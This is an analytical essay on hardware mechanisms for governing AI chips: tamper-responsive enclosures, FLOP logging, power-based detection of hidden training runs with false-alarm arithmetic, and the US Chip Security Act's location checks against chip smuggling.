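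Even without flaws, a generous baseline also weakens the lock, while a very restrictive one gives the owner little protection. Aarne and Petrie expect the technical problems to be too hard to solve in early versions and suggest adding a baseline later. Owners would therefore have the least protection against always failures in the first generation of devices, when false alarms and faulty updates are likely to be most common.

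### The owner's "always" and the rival's "never"

The American government wanted both "always" and "never" from its weapons, and either failure would have harmed it. Its generals and civilian officials disagreed about which to emphasise, but the same arsenal was meant to protect them all.

For AI chips, the two failures hurt different parties. The owner is harmed when a lock stops permitted work, and may benefit when it lets forbidden work through. A rival state fears the forbidden work but loses nothing if the lock destroys the owner's chips by mistake. It might even welcome the mistake, since having fewer chips would slow its competitor's progress. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, no official in Washington gained from a dud W47 warhead.

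So neither party can be trusted to choose the error rates alone. An owner would want insensitive sensors and a generous baseline, and a rival would want the opposite. The same distrust complicates the choice of who builds the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs might make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's enclosures to be strong. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips. Pakistan declined American locks for its nuclear weapons out of a similar fear. Aarne and Petrie's objection seems to apply also to enclosures that can destroy their contents, since the bloc making them could set the sensors to be slightly too sensitive.

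If both sides put the same lock on their own chips, both benefit from its strength and suffer from its false alarms, so both have reason to want a reasonable balance. This works only while the lock holds equally on both sides. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly learn to bypass its own locks and then block any change to the rules, leaving its rivals' chips restricted while its own run freely. They conclude that an agreement only to verify what chips do would probably be more stable, because a state that catches the other cheating can respond at once.

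In their simple model of a race between two blocs, an agreement can hold if an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, winning is worth no more than 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first side to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. At those limits, if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the agreement. If catastrophe is much worse than defeat, keeping the agreement is clearly better, but frequent false alarms from a bad lock would still make the agreement less valuable and cheating more tempting.

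An owner may nevertheless prefer a lock to the alternatives. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an agreement under which inspectors would switch off any hardware whose use they could not verify and, as a last resort, shut down the whole facility. Checks on individual chips would let permitted work continue. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) makes the broader claim that such checks would let countries escape the trade-off between wide access to AI and tight restrictions on it. If a government would otherwise ban a chip from export, a locked version is certainly more useful to the buyer than none. But whoever sets the lock still has to trade access against restriction, and the buyer bears the consequences of the lock's errors.

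Model developers also have a reason to want tamper response, because it protects their models from thieves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks for comprehensive tamper protection on the AI chips that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and says the response may include erasing sensitive data. In this case, as with nuclear weapons, the same party is harmed by both kinds of failure. The developer loses the model if a thief gets in and loses working time if the alarm is false.

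### Parts and prototypes by late 2026

Researchers have built parts of a FlexHEG, but in April 2026 Ansari classed the full design as technically plausible and lacking a working prototype. Ansari rated the idea of several governments approving training runs lower, as speculative.

Secure enclosures for small devices are an established product. In 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold cryptographic processors with the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken those models, though researchers had broken an older one from IBM. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through air holes, cooling pipes or the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne think a powerful state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues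 also list protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

Several groups have worked on pieces of the design. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented a method for making a GPU (the usual type of AI chip) destroy itself. They had developed and tested it with commercially available products. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use at high resolution. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related method, which can raise an alarm about undeclared work but does not block it. The non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security demonstrated a way to protect a model leased to an untrusted customer, using security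 features that some processors already have.

None of this work establishes how often a complete device would destroy or block a chip by mistake. Finding out would require running many enclosed chips for years in ordinary data centres.

Other researchers are trying to do without a trusted device on every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes network taps and a separate auditing system, intended to remove the need for chips that both sides trust. If such a monitor gives a false alarm, inspectors can investigate while the chips keep running.

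Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that an outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could have a system ready in two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing hardware. For a version built into the chips themselves, they estimated one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. On those figures, a manufacturer that began in January 2027 would finish the transition between late 2030 and late 2034.

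## Telling forbidden training from permitted work

A coded lock on a warhead only has to check that a code is correct, but a chip that enforces a limit on training has to identify the kind of work it is doing. The same multiplication might be part of a chatbot's answer, a small training run that the rules allow, or a large one that they forbid. If the chip misclassifies the computation, it can block permitted work (an always failure) or allow forbidden training (a never failure), even when every part functions and every licence arrives on time.

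Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to check that a data centre is not running a large training run. One is accounting, in which the data centre records every job, inspectors re-run a sample, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden run. The other is to classify the work from outward signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expected classification to be difficult against a government determined to cheat. At least four studies tested classification in 2026.

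### Counting FLOP across a whole run

Nothing inside a single chip shows whether it is part of a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips or a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 320. Over 90 days, each chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in either run, and the work is of much the same kind.

The owner's word is not enough either. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is running inference when all of it is training one model. A developer could also describe the stages of one large run as several unrelated small ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose attaching the count to the data, so that it follows the model from chip to chip. The guarantee processor beside each chip would keep the count:

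1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its own FLOP count to zero.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher count.

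The sum of the log is the most computation that could have influenced the data. For a million chips, the log takes up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

A single running total would be simpler, but it would count the same work repeatedly. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. B's total is now 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but only 3,000 operations took place. Separate entries for A and B would keep the total at 3,000. In a real training run the error would compound, because the chips exchange data at every step. Two chips that swapped totals and added them 40 times would overstate their work by a factor of more than 500 billion, and the lock would stop even a tiny permitted run.

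The log can still overstate the relevant computation, because it includes everything that could have influenced a model. Suppose a developer trains a small model on text written by two large ones, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model's count would start at 1.2 × 10²⁶, so a limit of 10²⁶ would stop its training immediately. Some regulators would want this result, since a small model can pick up abilities from a large one. But if the developer used the large models only to correct spelling, stopping the training would be an always failure, because the lock would block work that should be permitted.

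Data from outside the cluster creates another difficulty, because the owner could bring the results of an earlier run back in as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data and vouch for it, or that the system could refuse data until it is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, an owner who carried results from one run to the next would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But an honest developer with new data would also have to wait three months or find an auditor.

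Each guarantee processor also needs a reliable count of its own chip's work. It could use the chip's internal counters or read the code the chip runs, but both depend on trusting the chip. A power meter owned by the inspectors avoids that problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much such a meter could establish about a chip's work in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy for one operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format, so the same power reading could come from very different amounts of work.

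Even if inspectors could confirm the number format of the declared work, they could not use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This is a worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity in a test on real hardware. The worst-case bound fell to 5.9% only after they added several restrictions, including that inspectors re-run the declared work and that the hidden work is of a type already measured. If the 5.9% bound also held for 100,000 H100 chips, hidden work on them could match GPT-4's estimated training computation in about 40 days.

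Accounting for a whole facility has a similar margin. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Its owner would have to explain 92% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁵. A run spread over many sites is harder to rule out, because the unexplained hours may be too few for the run at any one site but enough in total. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

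### Recognising training by its power and telemetry

Training and inference both pass data forward through the model, but training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training then updates the numbers and repeats the cycle. This cycle affects the chip's power draw, memory use and temperature, so a classifier can learn to recognize training from those measurements without seeing the model or its data.

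In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari used sensors already in Nvidia's chips to tell training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to the B200 data-centre chip, and read nine measurements once a second. The runs included training, inference and other work such as video processing and scientific simulation. Their classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When they left one type of GPU out of the fitting, accuracy on that type was still at least 99%.

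However, the owner's software reads these sensors and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if hardware protects the readings on their way from the chip to the inspector, so the method needs some of the tamper protection that FlexHEG is meant to provide.

Measuring a chip's power use with an outside sensor requires less trust in the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The update step in training helped the classifier most, because the chip draws less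 power while it waits for memory.

In November Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* described a monitor fitted only to the work that an operator had declared: generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. The monitor needed no examples of training, and it raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive time windows did not resemble the declared work. On the test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson tested one small model on one H200.

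A meter on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether they could detect training from a whole facility's power use. They used simulated readings because measurements from real data centres are proprietary. In large training runs, the chips all compute and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. A program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

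Disguised training was harder to catch. Among cases of a kind that their classifiers had not seen, Rahman and Tajdari detected 43–87% of the hardest, and Gargiulo and Kulp detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The facility-level method caught at least 87% of the most elusive runs within a day.

The October study of facility power also exposed a limit on what any power meter can establish. Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers five control loads that did not train a model:

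- a job that went through every step of training and then discarded the result;
- a job that computed how a model should change but never changed it;
- a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI;
- a power controller that switched up and down;
- inference requests that arrived in regular bursts.

Each of the three classifiers labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of the simulated traces. A better classifier would not solve this, because any method that uses only power data must give the same label to two jobs with the same pattern of power use.

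An agreement might forbid large training runs but allow small ones, which would set off the June and September classifiers just as readily. Telling the two apart requires counting their FLOP, so classification can narrow down which jobs need counting but cannot replace the count.

### Why most alarms would be false

An accuracy of 98.2% may not be good enough for a lock. About 60% of the runs in the June experiment were training, but forbidden training would be rare in a data centre that mostly obeys the rules.

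Suppose that one window in 1,000 is forbidden training and the rest are permitted work other than training. Of a million windows, 1,000 are forbidden, and the June classifier catches 989 of them. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the 999,000 permitted windows, or about 30,600, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. If another 5% of windows were permitted training, the share of alarms that pointed to forbidden training would fall to about 1.2%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are this rare, because a device that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

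The next table shows how the share of alarms that are true depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common violations are. It assumes that the classifier catches 98.9% of forbidden windows.

| Permitted windows wrongly flagged | True alarms if 1 window in 100 is forbidden | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

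In a facility that obeys the rules completely, every alarm is false, however good the classifier is, so the owner cares how often alarms come. The November result, one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, if the rate held and the alarms were independent. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, ordinary faults would interrupt a job of that size about twice an hour. A lock that halted the job at every false alarm would stop it about every third of a second, nearly 6,000 times as often as those faults, and the job would never get going.

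The November figure is also much less certain than it looks. The one false alarm occurred during idle time, which made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised none during the 28 minutes of active inference, but so short a test is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. On 100,000 busy chips, that could mean 630,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could also be far below one in 8.8 hours.

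A tolerable rate of false automatic halts is easier to estimate. If they are allowed to add 10% to the ordinary rate of interruptions, each chip can have one about every 510,000 hours, or 58 years. The November rate was about 58,000 times higher. To meet this limit, a classifier that judges each chip every 30 seconds could wrongly flag only about one 30-second window of permitted work in 60 million, whereas the June classifier wrongly flagged one in 33.

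### Combining evidence over time and chips

These comparisons treat each window as a separate decision, but a large training run lasts for weeks and uses thousands of chips, so an inspector can wait for more evidence.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham compared each five-minute window from their facility meter with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work and scored it. A window that looked more like training than about 99% of the permitted ones scored 5, and the most ordinary windows scored 0.5. The program multiplied the scores and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. Five windows in a row with a score of 5 are enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. The highest possible score is about 35, so two windows in a row with that score would raise an alarm within ten minutes.

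Scores for permitted work average no more than 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the meter runs. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, Kimpson and colleagues had three false alarms, close to that rate. Judging each window separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would have produced nearly three false alarms a day.

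Combining evidence from many chips can be even more powerful. If the June classifier has a 3.06% chance of wrongly flagging each of 100,000 chips, it will flag about 3,060 in a typical window, and that number will rarely vary by more than 160 by chance. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips would add about 960 alarms. The total would reveal the run within 30 seconds, even though most of the alarms would be false.

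Common-mode failures would undermine both methods. A company may run the same program on thousands of chips for months, and a classifier that mistakes the program for training will make that mistake on every chip and in every window. The regular bursts of inference in the October study would cause this kind of failure, because they looked like training almost every time.

In the November study, Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. One labelled every window of prompt-reading as training, although a chatbot has to read each prompt before it can answer. The other made that mistake in 2.4% of windows. The two teams recorded the current differently, so this was not a fair test of either version, but it shows that a classifier with good average results can fail on a whole category of permitted work in a new setting.

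### Approved workloads and movable thresholds

If owners declare their work in advance, the monitor only has to check that the chip is doing what the owner said, rather than recognise every possible kind of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, this worked well when the monitor had recordings of all the declared work. Without recordings of prompt-reading, it flagged 100% of prompt-reading. With recordings of answer-writing alone, it raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle.

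These alarms are easy to correct, since the owner can ask for a new recording. But software changes often, and each new kind of work would set off the alarm until inspectors had recorded it. The recordings also need to cover several days. In a small trial using a recording from a single session, the method flagged 11% of the same work during the rest of that session and 29% on other days. A company with hundreds of models and constantly changing demand would need many more recordings, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

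Incomplete recordings can also make a monitor miss training without any warning. In one trial, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that taught the monitor what was normal, but included it in those that set the alarm threshold. Idle time then scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of training but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. As with the W47's corroded mechanism, only a deliberate test would reveal the fault. When Kimpson gave this monitor known examples of training, it flagged 0.17% of them, while the working version flagged all of them.

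Another way to avoid misjudgements is to limit what the chip can do. Petrie and Aarne consider software that gives developers access to the chip only through a short list of approved functions. If the list has no function for a forbidden kind of work, nobody has to recognise that work, so there are no false positives. But developers would have to rewrite their programs and could not try methods missing from the list. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting outside connections, as a baseline ruleset might. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have an outside link fast enough for a chatbot's text but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. This limit would stop some permitted work, such as a medium-sized training run, but it would do so predictably.

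Regulators could also move the alarm threshold, but choosing where to set it is a simple case of the always-never dilemma, because missing less training means raising more false alarms. The June classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and Rahman and Tajdari note that different users would want different thresholds. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid flagging its customers.

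To see how steep the trade-off might be, suppose the classifier's scores for training and for other work each follow a bell curve, with the two curves placed to match the June error rates.

| Permitted windows wrongly flagged | Training windows caught |
|---|---|
| 3.06% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 60 million | 9% |

The last row meets the standard for an automatic halt but catches only 9% of windows. If the windows were independent, a chip that kept training would still have about a 99% chance of setting off the alarm within 25 minutes. A strict threshold therefore suits long runs, which give the classifier thousands of chances. However, nobody has shown that real scores follow these curves so far from the average, where a few unusual but permitted jobs could produce most of the scores. And if the classifier misses a job in one window, it may miss it in every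 window.

### Calling an inspector or stopping the chip

An alarm that prompts an inspection can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If one window in 1,000 is forbidden, inspectors who chose windows at random would examine 1,000 for each violation they found. If they followed the June classifier's alarms, they would examine about 32. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not establish that anyone cheated. The owner may have made a mistake in the declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

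The investigation can start with a small check, such as re-running part of the job on a trusted computer. Suppose this second check catches 95% of forbidden work and wrongly flags 1% of permitted work. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's, the share of alarms that are true rises from 3% to 75%. If it repeats a tenth of the first classifier's false alarms, the share rises only to 22%. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the contents of the chip's memory, rather than another reading of its power use.

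But inspectors could not follow up separate alarms from every chip. If they could investigate ten a day in a facility with 100,000 chips, each chip could have a false alarm only once in 240,000 hours, about 27,000 times less often than in the November test. Inspectors would need to combine the evidence and judge the facility as a whole. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per facility per day, an inspectorate watching 500 facilities would have one about every two days. An alarm would then be accurate enough to justify an inspection, if the October results hold for real power supplies and inspectors already know which permitted jobs resemble training.

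An automatic halt needs much stronger evidence. For a lock that judges chips one by one, a target of one false halt per 510,000 chip-hours is practical to test. About 1.5 million chip-hours of permitted work without a false halt would support the target with 95% confidence. The trial would take 15 hours on 100,000 chips or nine weeks on 1,000, and it would destroy nothing, unlike a test of an enclosure's tamper response. But it would have to include the kinds of work that customers will run later. A new program that resembled training could stop thousands of chips at once, and testing the lock on a random sample of last year's jobs would not reveal that problem.

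The daily test could be used to halt a whole facility. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, it would wrongly stop the facility about once every 2.7 years. If inspectors took a week to clear each mistake, the owner would lose about 0.7% of working time. An AI developer might accept that loss, but essential services would need a baseline ruleset to keep running, and someone would need the authority to reverse the halt quickly.

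None of the four studies comes close to supporting an automatic halt. The tests on real hardware used one chip or a single server with up to eight chips, and the facility study was a simulation. For large runs, an automatic halt would also have little advantage over a prompt inspection. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so if inspectors took three days to confirm an alarm, about a tenth of the run would be completed in that time. The authority could then withhold the next operating licence. If the owner refused to let the inspectors in, the authority could withhold the licence for that reason, without relying on the classifier's output.

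## The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are without switching them off

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. These checks can show officials roughly where a chip is, but they can't control what it does. A chip that fails a check keeps computing while people decide how to respond. This means a faulty check can't interrupt an honest owner's training run, but a smuggler can also keep using a chip after it fails.

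The bill is a response to smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy them through a reseller, kept them in a nearby data centre until inspectors were satisfied, then sent them to China. Setting up a shell company can take a few hours and a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it.

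### Turning a delay into a distance

The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the signal went both ways.

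Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the greatest possible distance.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is in a Malaysian data centre 40 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the round trip takes 0.4 milliseconds. If signing and network equipment add another 0.6 milliseconds, the reply arrives after one millisecond. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 150 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip of about 13 milliseconds at the speed of light, so the chip is not in China.

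Now suppose the data centre's network provider sends the traffic through Jakarta, about 900 kilometres away. The signal travels roughly 1,800 kilometres in each direction, and the round trip takes 18 milliseconds. The chip has not moved, but the server can establish only that it is within a radius of 2,700 kilometres, which includes Hainan. Officials could assume that all signals travel at fibre speed, which would shrink the radius to 1,800 kilometres and just exclude the island. But a smuggler could exploit that assumption by using a microwave link, which is faster than fibre.

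Congestion also makes chips at their reported locations look too far away. It varies from moment to moment, so the server can repeat the check and keep the shortest delay. If one signal in 20 gets through without queuing, 100 attempts have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Repeating the check doesn't help with a permanent detour like the one through Jakarta. That requires a server closer to the chip or a different route.

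A fast reply is thus strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply shows very little, because the chip might be in China or just on a poor network. Even a fast reply is reliable only if the key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so location checks need some protection against tampering too.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. It may not even distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

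### From 180 days to a year

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
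| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Enhanced mechanisms that the commerce secretary finds appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them |

The secretary would have up to two years after the assessment to require enhanced mechanisms, so these might not arrive until about four years after the bill became law. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. The Commerce Department could act sooner.

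In July 2026 reports said that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This greatly improved the Act's prospects, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. On 4 December negotiators had yet to release the final defence package, so the Act was close to passing but its wording could still change.

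### Audits, attestations and pings

Under the committee's text, a chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. According to Rehman, the text gives about four options, the Commerce Department chooses among them, and one is enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, names three: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals, or pings.

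| Mechanism | What it can establish | How a smuggler could evade it | Burden on an honest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Move the chips afterwards | Staff time and access for inspectors |
| Attestation | The company has formally stated where the chips are | Lie | Paperwork |
| Ping | Something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance | Copy the key, or go offline and blame a fault | Explaining slow or missing replies |

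These options differ so much in strength that the law's effect would depend heavily on which the department chose. The Malaysian smuggler passed an inspection and would presumably have signed an attestation. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the text need not be surprise visits, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. However, even a surprise visit would have exposed the Malaysian scheme only if it came after the chips had left.

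The provisions that Rehman quotes require verification and reports, but none requires a chip to stop, slow down or wait for permission. The closest they come is the secretary's power to require "enhanced" mechanisms, which might let a future administration ask for more than location checks. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, plans a separate, stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. His plan suggests that the Chip Security Act does not already contain such a requirement.

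The committee's text also leaves out many chips. The main duty covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It excludes chips in American data centres and, it seems, chips already installed abroad that stay where they are. The duty also doesn't depend on what a chip computes, so a forbidden training run in an approved building would pass every check.

### Beijing's questions and Nvidia's answer

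Chinese officials raised the possibility of hidden controls long before Congress settled on a text. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of a "backdoor", or hidden way into a device, in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Only weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume.

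Chinese buyers had reason to worry that they could buy the H20 legally, build a business on it and then lose the chips in a dispute between the two governments. Beijing also had a commercial interest in raising doubts about a foreign product that competed with Chinese chips. Its objection to the defence bill in July 2026 was broader. Chow quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington who warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and said the United States should stop hobbling Chinese companies.

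Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered the suspicions in a blog post on 5 August 2025. He wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches (built-in controls that let an outsider turn a device off) and should not have them. He argued that such a control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. In his view, features that let people find or wipe a lost phone are different because the phone's owner chooses and controls them.

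In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been far more confident in private technical discussions. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

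Foster sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own products support much of it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool so that US export officials could audit them. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as one very large training cluster uses. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

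The association was fair to call pings "untested" as a defence against smugglers. The tool works for 100,000 chips whose owners installed it willingly, but it has not been tested against owners who want to deceive it. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the bill would also accept audits and attestations, and Nvidia says it already visits customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

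### Is every off-switch a vulnerability?

Reber's argument is correct in a narrow sense. Anyone who gains control of an off-switch can stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong, and a switch shared by a million chips could stop them all at once. Operating licences carry a similar risk if the authority loses its signing key. The Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a backdoor for government officials, is also a bad precedent. CNAS, which favours security mechanisms on AI chips, describes its weaknesses as severe.

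But a weakness may be worth accepting for the protection that comes with it. The United States accepted one when it put coded locks on its nuclear weapons, despite Sandia's warning that an enemy might exploit remote control. Because it owned the weapons, it both bore the risk and benefited from the locks. A foreign company that buys an AI chip would bear the risk of an off-switch, while most of the benefit would go to the American government. Nvidia's objection is therefore much stronger as a defense of its customers than as a general rule of engineering.

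The objection is also about kill switches, and a location check doesn't need one. An intruder who took over the checking server could learn where chips are or falsely report their owners as smugglers, who might then lose future deliveries, but could not turn off a hospital's computers. Adding any code to a chip creates some new risk, but a small signing routine on a chip that already accepts firmware updates adds much less than a mechanism that can halt the chip. Nvidia could therefore reject kill switches in 2025 and require location checks in 2026 without contradicting itself, although the neoclouds no longer have the choice that Reber had emphasised.

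How well location checks deter smuggling depends on what happens after a chip fails one. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of $50 on every $100 of chips and loses $200 if caught. Smuggling stops being profitable on average once the chance of being caught reaches 20%. If location checks flag 90% of smuggled chips, officials have to catch the smuggler in more than 22% of flagged cases. If they manage it in only 10%, the overall chance is 9% and the smuggler still expects to make $27.50 per $100 of chips.

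A lock deters smuggling even if no smuggler ever goes to court, because a buyer in China will pay little for a chip that stops working within a week, unless the buyer can break the lock. A reliable lock therefore deters smuggling better than a report does. This advantage shrinks if well-equipped buyers can defeat the lock, and honest owners suffer when it disables their chips by mistake.

### After a chip fails the check

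Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would write a rule requiring reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security whenever there is evidence of tampering or a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Location checks need this allowance because a chip can fail one when its traffic is routed through Jakarta, and the owner can then fix the route before anyone suspects smuggling.

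Suppose a million exported chips are subject to pings. The check fails for 1,000 chips that smugglers have taken and for 5,000 others with ordinary network problems. Only one failed check in six comes from a smuggled chip, but that is still accurate enough to guide investigators. Most false alarms would mean some time and a letter for the owner, as with those from workload monitors. If the same check controlled a lock, it would stop 5,000 legitimately held chips. A data centre with 16,384 chips would lose about 82 on average, and in synchronous training one stopped chip could hold up the rest.

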